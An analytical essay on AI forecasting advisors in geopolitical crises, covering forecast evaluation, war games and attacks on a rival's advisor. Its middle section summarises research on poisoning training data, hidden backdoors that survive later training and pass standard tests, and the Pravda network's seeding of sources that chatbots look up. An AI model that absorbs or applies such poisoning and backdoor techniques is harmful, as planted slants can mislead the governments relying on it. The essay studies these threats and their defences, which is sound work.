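Very few studies have waited long enough to score long-range forecasts. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) used predictions that 47 people made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of them resolved in 2022. Participants judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, also how likely various borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation.

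Specialists forecast nuclear weapons questions better than other participants did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated. The specialists' advantage came from distinguishing the countries that would test a bomb from those that wouldn't, and they scored twice as high on this as the other participants.

Specialists did no better than non-specialists on border questions (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with time 2.5 times faster on these questions than on those about nuclear weapons. Both groups underestimated the probability of border changes on average, though the shortfall was clearly larger than chance only for the five-year forecasts. The border questions are closer to what a leader contemplating war would ask, since they covered disputes such as those between Russia and Ukraine and between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

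The study is small, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues show that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and that a nuclear war would have erased it. Participants could answer only in steps of 10 percent, and 65 percent of their answers were zero.

There is no comparable study of AI systems because they have not existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI on questions that take years to resolve, but he has no rigorous test to support this.

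### Tests on past events

Testers could avoid the wait by asking an advisor about events that happened after its knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues show that the questions themselves can easily give away the answers. One set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by then only if the war had already broken out. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in that set had the same flaw, and at least 10 percent of another set were trivial for similar reasons.

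Search engines can also leak later information when results are limited by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Models may also have been trained on later data than their developers state. An OpenAI model with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of the meeting, though it might have guessed from earlier reports.

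Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge came after the forecast date. The Metaculus synthesis cites an experiment in which Brier scores differed by 52 percent between models that pretended not to know the outcome and models that did not know it.

The safest method is to ask only about events after the model's training ended. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does this with 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, later than the training cutoffs of all eight models it tests. But for a new model, this test can cover only the few months since its training, which brings back the problem with short-range questions. To test ten-year forecasts this way, a developer would have to train a model only on text more than ten years old, and a government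 would learn little from that model about the one it actually uses.

An intelligence service might do better to test its advisor on crises from its own archives. A model trained on the public history of the 1973 crisis has learned how it ended, but it would not recognise a minor scare that never became public. However, the service would then be testing its advisor only on crises that did not escalate.

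### Judging forecasts without the answer

Some checks need no outcome, such as whether an advisor's probabilities agree with one another. If it gives a 2 percent chance of war in each of the next ten years, regardless of what happened in earlier years, its chance of war over the decade should be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Adding the yearly figures would give 20 percent, and averaging them would give 2. The errors from these shortcuts are larger over longer periods. In Tetlock and colleagues' example, a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war amounts to 63 percent over a century, while averaging gives 1 percent and adding gives 100.

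A tester can find an inconsistency between forecasts in minutes, and it proves that at least one of them is wrong. Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are right. An advisor that gave every crisis the same 20 percent chance of war would pass, and so would the intelligence assumptions known as the Concept, which misled Israel in 1973 without contradicting each other.

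Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say about the same question. If the groups cannot communicate, each one's best strategy is often to work out the truth and expect the others to do the same. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on questions with checkable answers and found it about as accurate as ordinary scoring. The method fails when everyone shares a mistake. Israeli intelligence officers in September 1973 would have predicted one another's forecasts very well, but most shared the mistaken view that Egypt and Syria were unlikely to attack. Two AI advisors built on the same commercial model could match closely even if neither had any accurate information about the rival.

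Experts can instead grade an advisor's reasoning. In a trial for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the startup FutureSearch's system estimated a 7 percent chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. A doctor could check its reasons today, including the number of cold viruses and the time needed for clinical trials, but not whether the figure should have been 7 percent or 20. Graders may also discount arguments that clash with their own view of the world, as the Israeli colonel did with the 2023 warning about Hamas. Tetlock and colleagues' border results are another reason for caution, since expert graders may not be able to predict what will happen.

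Testers can simulate a war as many times as they want. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build and fight over civilisations. Researchers can run a saved game many times and count how often each result occurs. They can then score a forecast against the true probability instead of a single outcome, which removes most of the noise. They can also change one thing, such as whether a player makes a threat, and measure its effect. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) cites another simulated-world benchmark, ForecastBench-Sim.

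An advisor that masters Freeciv has learned the rules that the game's programmers wrote. Real wars depend on things the programmers left out or got wrong, such as how hard Ukrainians would fight in 2022. The Institute hopes, more modestly, to learn how much less accurate AI systems are on questions about cause and effect than on ordinary questions. That loss of accuracy might be similar in the game and in the world.

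### A rival's advisor seen from outside

A government can read its own advisor's forecasts when testing it, but it usually cannot read its rival's. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that even a precise forecast is hard to check when the information needed to judge it is not public, and here the forecast is secret too. A foreign ministry can look up how a rival's companies rank on ForecastBench, but those scores don't reflect the rival's secret intelligence, and a government system need not appear on any leaderboard. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen worries that "maybe Russia or China has better systems." He offers no evidence, and there is probably no public evidence he could offer.

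A can learn a little about the quality of B's advisor from B's behaviour. Suppose A thinks B's advisor is equally likely to be right two times in three or five times in six, and B then judges eight of ten crises correctly. A should raise its estimate of the chance that B has the more accurate kind of advisor only from 50 to about 60 percent. This assumes that B's leader always followed the advice, and that A can tell good judgement from good luck.

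A state considering preventive war needs to estimate how good its rival's advisor will be next year, which means forecasting progress in AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. It lists among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

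Testing error can make equally good advisors appear to differ. With the standard deviation of 0.15 used above and 50 questions, two equally good advisors will appear at least 0.02 apart about a third of the time. If a ministry tests ten such advisors on 50 questions and buys the one with the best score, that advisor will seem about 0.023 better than the average of the ten. A government can correct for this if it knows roughly how much leading advisors differ. If their true differences are typically about 0.01, a measured lead of 0.04 on 50 questions suggests a true lead of about 0.007.

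A forecaster's score can also change when the forecasts don't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' ForecastBench score fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although they had made their forecasts once, in 2024. The benchmark calculates scores relative to the difficulty of its whole pool of questions, which had become harder. Comparing an April score for people with an August score for a machine would therefore have distorted the gap between them.

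Such errors could be costly, since in the single-demand game A's false belief that B was better informed always led to war.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Waiting years for outcomes still doesn't test an advisor fairly if leaders act on its forecasts. Suppose an advisor gives 100 warnings, each correctly putting the chance of attack at 70 percent if nobody responds. If nobody does, 70 attacks follow and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. If the leader prepares each time and half the would-be attackers back down, only 35 attacks follow and the score rises to 0.35. The advisor then scores worse than one that always answered 50 percent, which would get 0.25, because its warnings helped prevent attacks. Sealing the forecasts hides them from the rival, but the advisor's own government still reads them and acts.

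The advisor could instead give two probabilities of attack, such as 70 percent if the leader does nothing and 35 percent if the leader mobilises. A tester could score whichever one matched the leader's choice. This requires more crises, which are scarce, because each one tests only half of the forecast. The results can also mislead. Leaders tend to mobilise in the most dangerous crises, so attacks may follow mobilisation more often than inaction even if mobilising always makes an attack less likely.

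Leaders deciding what to demand or offer need conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted a year later thought AI systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

The effect on the record also matters if a developer trains an advisor on its past scores. In the example above, this training would push the advisor's warnings from 70 percent towards 35, and a leader who saw only 35 percent might not prepare.

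## Deceiving, poisoning and degrading a rival's advisors

An advisor that learns from its own past scores can come to understate a danger by accident, and a rival has reasons to cause the same error on purpose. The rival may want to blind the advisor so that it gives no useful answer in a crisis, or bias it so that its answers suit the rival. It may also want the owner to distrust the advisor and ignore good advice, which doesn't require altering the advice. The owner will usually notice a blinded advisor, but a biased one can seem to work normally.

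An attacker can reach an AI advisor through its training data, the sources it looks up, the sensors that feed it, the companies that supply it, or the staff who run it. Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated material in the first two. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI has no new kinds of weakness, and that people are still the most vulnerable part of the system. Intelligence services deceived each other's human advisors long before AI, and those cases show what such an attack has to achieve.

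### Double-Cross and Ultra

During the Second World War, Britain's security service, MI5, caught almost every German agent who reached the country and persuaded some to work for Britain. A committee decided what these double agents would report to Germany. Its chairman, the Oxford historian John Masterman, wrote in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

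The committee could also see the results of its deception. Ultra, the intelligence Britain obtained by breaking enemy codes, included the German secret service's own messages, which showed whether the Germans believed a report and what they wanted to know next.

In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England to make Germany expect the main invasion near Calais rather than in Normandy. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, told the Germans he had more than twenty helpers, all imaginary. Three days after the Normandy landings he reported that they were a diversion, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much credit he deserves, because German staff officers already expected an attack at Calais and overestimated the number of Allied divisions.

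The German flying-bomb attacks on London that summer are a closer parallel to an AI advisor with several sources. Double agents sent misleading reports of where the bombs had landed, so that the Germans would aim short of the city centre. Some bombs carried radio transmitters that correctly showed them falling short. By later accounts the German commander, Colonel Max Wachtel, compared the two and decided the transmitters must be faulty, because his superiors had assured him the agents were reliable. An AI advisor that weighted its sources by their past reliability could make the same mistake.

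### The Farewell affair

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began giving French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, thousands of documents about Soviet theft of Western technology. France told the United States. Gus Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that the CIA responded by arranging for the thieves to obtain faulty goods. By his account, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory.

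Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, gave a more dramatic version in *At the Abyss* (2004), writing that sabotaged control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Weiss mentions no explosion, and nobody has produced independent evidence of one on that scale. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, remembered only a smaller blast that spring and blamed poor construction. Sceptics also doubt that Soviet pipelines of the time relied on such software.

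Weiss believed that the United States would gain even if Moscow discovered the scheme, because the Soviets would then doubt everything their technology thieves had collected. Similarly, a rival could gain by convincing a government that its AI advisor had been compromised, even if it had not been.

### How much poison a model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 planted documents affected models of very different sizes about equally. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of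 the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Researchers had once assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

The planted behaviour, writing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, was simple, and Anthropic describes it as low-stakes. An owner would notice gibberish at once, but a slanted estimate of a rival's army might pass for an honest one. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The figure of 250 is not a fixed threshold either, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

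Two 2026 studies tested whether the effects of poisoned training data survive later training, and their results differed for different kinds of poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, judged that text planted on public websites can get through developers' filters. They then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, this shifted the models' preferences by almost 20 percentage points. After further training on clean data, about 7 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 3 in the two largest. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a hidden response to a specific cue survived later training on clean data, more strongly in larger models, and that ordinary tests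 of ability did not reveal it.

A rival that wanted to make a leader generally too hopeful or too fearful would need something like the first kind of poison, whose effects mostly disappeared. The second kind is more like sabotage held in reserve. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so neither shows what would happen to a government's advisor. Passing standard tests would not prove that an advisor had not been poisoned. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites an experiment in which misinformation in 0.001 percent of a model's medical training text led to harmful answers that standard tests missed.

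States also influence training data openly, by publishing a lot. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. An advisor trained on that data will have learned a good deal about Xinjiang from official accounts.

Propaganda may also mislead the state that produces it. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article about Russian efforts to influence chatbots, mentions a test in which Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its answers in Russian. If Russian leaders used an advisor built on similar material, it could repeat their own claims to them.

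### The Pravda network

False material takes effect sooner when it is planted in the sources an AI system looks up than in its training data, because the owner doesn't have to train a new model first. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network's roughly 150 websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read the sites, so researchers suspect the intended audience is AI systems.

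NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading AI tools on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims 33 percent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

The Harvard Misinformation Review then published a re-test with a very different result. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, usually with some sign that the claim was unverified or disputed. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for wording questions to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim to flag it.

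Almost all references to Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the references to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce, rather than to successful manipulation. Their sample was small, and 5 of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard's audit.

The evidence from 2026 is also mixed:

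| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NDR, a German broadcaster | 30 queries | Chatbots cited the Pravda network twice |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | Chatbots did "surprisingly well" |
| Demos, a British think tank | Claims by a sanctioned Russian group, 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported the claims |
| Global Disinformation Index (GDI) | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage, two models | About 70 percent repeated contested claims |

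Volný reports the NDR figures, and the second row comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Miller summarises the Demos study, which he co-wrote, in *AI Manipulation*. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that another 31 percent of the answers used the Russian group's stories without attribution, and that 52 percent rebutted them. flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about one time in six, but argues that Demos did not show that Russia deliberately rigged the sources.

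The last row comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Among answers that repeated a false claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 percent, which is roughly a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's. Asked eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

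The results of these tests probably differ more because of the questions than because of the chatbots. Chatbots do well on widely reported subjects and badly where the only reports come from one side. Leaders in a crisis tend to ask the second kind of question, such as who holds a village that no journalist has reached. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a data void artificially, and a state creates one when it keeps reporters out of a war zone. A government can check such claims with its own satellites and agents, so the chatbot tests probably overstate how easily it would be misled.

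*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The files include plans for imitation encyclopedias, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape how people and AI chatbots understand politics. RBC-Ukraine counts 73 documents, the latest from April 2026. The plans do not show that the scheme worked, and a contractor has reason to exaggerate its influence to its clients.

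### Fooling cameras and image recognition

An advisor's estimate of a rival's strength depends partly on counting aircraft, ships and launchers in images. In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres lying on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres make it harder for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the bombers from drones, so fooling software may not have been their main purpose. Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles by August 2022, according to *The Washington Post*. Those decoys fooled human operators using drones, and nobody has shown that AI was involved.

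Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an American test in which eight Marines tried to reach a detection system undetected. All eight succeeded. Some somersaulted towards it and two hid under a cardboard box. The system had learned to recognise people walking.

Errors like these are especially dangerous when the software reports high confidence in them. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental Air Force targeting system had been right about 25 percent of the time on unfamiliar images while reporting 90 percent confidence. No enemy had interfered with the system, but a rival that can create unfamiliar conditions could cause the same failure at will.

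### What an attack does to the risk of war

Whether deception leads to war depends on whether it lowers or raises the victim's estimate of its chance of winning. In the basic bargaining example, with even odds and a war that costs each side 0.1, B will concede up to 0.6. If A corrupts B's advisor so that it puts B's chance of winning at 0.3, B will concede up to 0.8, and A gets a better deal without fighting. If the advisor instead puts B's chance at 0.75, B will demand more than A is willing to give, and they fight.

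A state might still want its rival to be too optimistic. Egypt's deception in 1973 helped it achieve surprise. A state that hides its forces for the same reason also makes itself look easier to beat, so its rival may start a crisis it would have avoided if it had known the truth.

Even deception that makes a rival pessimistic is risky if the deceiver cannot tell whether it has worked. Suppose A thinks there is a probability s that B's advisor has accepted the false estimate of 0.3. A can safely demand 0.6, or it can demand 0.8, which an undeceived B will refuse. A war is worth 0.4 to A, so A gambles when

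0.8 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) > 0.6,

which means when s is above one half. War follows whenever the deception has failed, so the risk can be almost 50 percent. With something like Ultra, A would know which case it was in and would demand 0.8 only from a B that had been taken in. A deceiver who can read the victim's reaction is therefore less likely to start a war by accident, although the victim loses more.

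Making a rival pessimistic about its future chances of winning is more dangerous than making it pessimistic about its present chances. In the two-prize example, a state attacks when 2 × p1 − p2 exceeds 1, where p1 and p2 are its chances of winning this year and next. If B's true chance is 0.6 in both years, the value is 0.6 and B keeps the peace. A deception that lowers both estimates to 0.4 reduces the value to 0.4, making B even less likely to attack. But if A plants exaggerated reports of a weapon that will arrive next year, and B's advisor lowers only next year's estimate to 0.1, the value rises to 1.1 and B attacks now.

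Disabling a rival's advisor can raise or lower the risk of war. In the single-demand game, war followed half the time when only B knew the true odds. If A disables B's advisor and both sides know it, they are equally ignorant and there is no war. If A wrongly believes that it has disabled the advisor, the risk stays at one half. The game leaves out fear, but a government whose warning system fails during a crisis may suspect that an attack is coming. This is one reason sabotage under a policy like mutual assured AI malfunction could provoke the war the policy aims to prevent.

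Discovering an attack on an advisor raises the same suspicion. Suppose B puts the chance that A is preparing for war at 5 percent, and thinks A would tamper with B's warning system 80 percent of the time if it were preparing for war and 20 percent of the time, as routine espionage, if it were not. If B finds tampering, it should raise its estimate to about 17 percent. If routine tampering happened 60 percent of the time, the estimate would rise only to about 7 percent. Tampering is therefore most alarming between states that rarely do it, or when it affects a system that matters mainly in wartime.

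B may not know whether it has found an attack. The Atlantic Council report warns that complex AI systems also fail by accident, and that their owners will struggle to tell foreign interference from a fault. A government could blame a rival for a software error, or dismiss real sabotage as a glitch.

### Defences

One defence is to check where each piece of information came from. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging or giving less weight to pages where strangers can post. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers went further and removed Russian state propaganda by source, including the Pravda network. They believe nobody had done this before when training a language model. Deleting such material suits a general assistant, but an advisor on Russia needs to know what Moscow is telling its people, so labelling it as propaganda would be better.

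Blocking known sites also leaves the data void in place. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, they turned up in its search results for 1 of 34 answers instead of 30. But 13 answers agreed with the false claim when Claude had the list, and 10 did when it didn't, too few to show a difference either way. An advisor that could say it had no reliable source would serve a leader better.

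Another defence is to ask several models. If each of three independent models has a 10 percent chance of being fooled, a majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if half of that 10 percent comes from planted material in a source that all three share, the majority will be wrong almost 6 percent of the time. Shared sources are common, so buying models from three companies does not guarantee independent answers. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 97 percent of the documents in one open training collection and all of the documents in two others.

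Decoy information can show what a rival is reading. In May 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. They told the base to report over unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon decoded a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. A government could put a harmless false detail in its advisor's files and watch whether the rival acts on it. If six details each had two versions, it could make 64 different copies and trace a leak to one of them. It would have to keep a record of the decoys, because its own advisor could otherwise treat them as facts.

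The Cipher Brief recommends better ways to authenticate signals and regular adversarial reviews, in which colleagues look for signs of poisoning. Such reviews could also measure how often planted reports mislead an advisor, which ordinary forecasting scores don't measure.

### When suspicion wastes good advice

A government that takes these threats seriously may reject advice that is correct. In 1943 and 1944, the valet of the British ambassador in Turkey sold Germany photographs of genuine secret documents, but some German leaders suspected a British trick and made little use of them. Stalin made a far more harmful error in June 1941, when a Soviet source in the German air ministry reported that preparations for an attack on the Soviet Union were complete. He dismissed the source as a spreader of disinformation, and Germany invaded within days.

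In the single-demand game, a small suspicion of poisoning can be enough to make war certain. When B's advisor is perfect and reports that A is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning rather than 0.4, B will concede up to 0.8. But B might think there is a 20 percent chance that A has poisoned the advisor so that it always reports that A is strong. The chance that A is strong, given the report, then falls from 100 to 83 percent, and B will concede only 0.75. If A doesn't know about the suspicion, it still demands 0.8. B then refuses whether A is strong or weak, so war always follows instead of half the time. As before, a more cautious A would demand a little less and avoid some of these wars.

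B can limit the damage by asking what A would want it to believe. In this example, a report that A is weak is still fully credible, since A would not have planted it. This works only if B knows who the poisoner might be and what that rival wants. Stalin suspected Britain, which had an obvious interest in drawing him into the war, so the true warnings of a German attack looked to him like British deception.

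## War games and expert assessments of a rival's AI lead

In July 2026, members of two US House committees, from both parties, played a war game against an AI agent that attacked the information officials use to make decisions, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. The members played Washington, and the agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027, in which China was effectively quarantining the island and preparing to attack the transport networks that American forces would need.

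Both sides spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets, and a side won at a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent began by disrupting ports on the West Coast for three to five days. It then also attacked logistics software and the companies that run it, and finally corrupted the data used to forecast demand and route cargo. In a real crisis, the delay would come just as Washington was trying to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal or starting a war.

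CSIS concluded that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but the game had no human team in the same role to compare it with, and nobody outside Beijing knows what China would do. The agent also responded to defences that the Americans had already set up. If a defender spread 30 tokens evenly over ten targets, an attacker who saw this could break through at five of them by putting six tokens on each, without any skill at prediction. The members of Congress could only defend, so the game gives no evidence about whether they would have chosen war or a settlement.

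### What players knew about the rival's AI

The 2023 *Algorithmic Stability* experiment by CSIS comes closer to a direct test. CSIS told only a randomly chosen group of players how advanced a rival's AI was. All 29 players played as Green, a nuclear power allied with a small state, Orange. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. Purple's scripted moves grew more violent whatever the players did.

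In the first round, the players chose three of 24 possible responses to the crisis, which ranged in severity from 1 to 6. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple struck targets across the region, including Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

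One group received an intelligence briefing on Purple's AI, which was about as good as Green's. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how good it was or how Purple used it.

| Measure | Rival's AI known and level | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, economic, military and information responses, round 1 | Over 60 percent of players combined several kinds | Same | No |
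| Severity of responses, round 1 | 10 at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 at level 1, 23 at level 3 | Not on average |
| Preferred target in Purple's military network | Decision-making systems | Weapons | No |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation, rounds 2 and 3 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Military response to the wide attack, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still without nuclear weapons | Yes |

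Players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to leave Purple a way out of the war. Those who didn't know argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping a heavy blow would make up for their lack of information. CSIS infers that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely, but only after fighting has begun.

That inference rests on a single significant result. CSIS compared the groups on at least six measures. If the briefing had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one significant difference about 26 percent of the time. The players in each group also talked together in a separate room, so one persuasive player could have swayed several others. The results showing no difference are weak evidence too. With 14 or 15 players in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is large for research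 on human behaviour.

Neither group faced a rival with better AI, so the experiment tested the effect of uncertainty about an advisor gap, not of the gap itself. Purple's script also ruled out a settlement. The comparison therefore cannot show whether players would have offered more, demanded less or attacked sooner against a better-advised opponent.

Players worried that Purple's AI would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, but they thought this unlikely because wars are rare and a system trained on past crises would predict another false alarm. That tendency would prevent some accidents, but a system with it would probably also have classified Egypt's exercise in October 1973 as routine, when the exercise was cover for an attack on Israel. Players who knew nothing about Purple's AI warned that cutting Purple's communications would leave its systems giving advice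 based on old information.

### Playing the side that is behind

Players can fall behind in *Intelligence Rising*, a board game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading technology companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers report that governments that see themselves losing the race sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers have become more concerned about this over time. Their evidence is the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years, not an experiment that varied the size of the lead. They also found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

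In RAND's Infinite Potential series, participants play senior American officials on the day after an AI crisis. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and RAND runs each scenario several times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on Two Moonshots, a scenario about the race between the United States and China to build AGI. Participants who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

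Everyone in that exercise was reacting to the same scenario, so the disagreement came from their beliefs about AI. But participants who already favoured a hard line may have been quicker to accept that the first mover would win. The causation could run in either direction, as with the link between confidence and force among the California students.

The series also includes Cyber Surprise, as Girven of RAND notes, and Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential*. In Robot Insurgency, the threat comes from rogue AI agents, not from a rival's lead.

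In Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, organised at Stanford's Hoover Institution, players from government, the military, industry and universities had a new AI tool and had to decide how to use it as tension rose between the United States and China over Taiwan. They were in the position of the better-advised leader, whereas most of the other games concern a leader who fears a better-advised rival.

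### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

In the most systematic expert assessment, RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash rated the risk of war as low in absolute terms. They examined three scenarios in which fear of a rival's AI, or the wish to protect a lead, could lead to war. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

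The comparison between the two motives fits the two-prize model, in which the state tempted to attack is strong now and expects to weaken. A state that already had AGI would also know that the technology worked, whereas a state trying to stop a rival from getting it would have to start a war based on a forecast.

In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash use: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever gets there first.

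Even then, to attack, a leader would also have to believe that the rival was committed to destroying his country, and that force could prevent this without causing a general war that destroyed it anyway. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who believed all this "might roll the iron dice". These conditions are demanding, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely. Their summary does not quantify "low", so readers may take it to mean anything from one chance in ten to one in a thousand.

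Analysts disagree widely about whether states would act against a rival's AI lead, and Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who expect them to. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument that the threat of sabotage would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone into three steps. China would have to expect that an American superintelligence would leave it powerless, then sabotage the American programme or threaten to, and the United States would have to back down to avoid a world war. War is most likely if the first two steps happen and the third doesn't. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 percent chance, deterrence would work about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the combination most likely to lead to war would occur about 15 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3).

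RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of a paper on preventive action, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do may make the pressure to attack especially strong, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this complacency may make preventive war less likely, though it also leads them to neglect other dangers.

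If so, warning leaders about the power of AI has a downside. Clark describes a choice between explaining to policymakers how much AI could change the world and saying little in the hope that the technology brings stability. The same problem arises with war games. The developers of *Intelligence Rising* want to raise awareness of the dangers of advanced AI as well as to study possible futures. A game that convinces an official that coming second in AI means ruin may instill the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

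Attacking a rival is already part of the policy debate. In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) published recommendations for competing and, where possible, cooperating with China on the way to AGI. Its analyst Jacob Stokes argues that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the United States should consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres before China had AGI, while weighing the risk of escalation. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States, so this does not show that a state would start a war to destroy one.

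### What a war game can show

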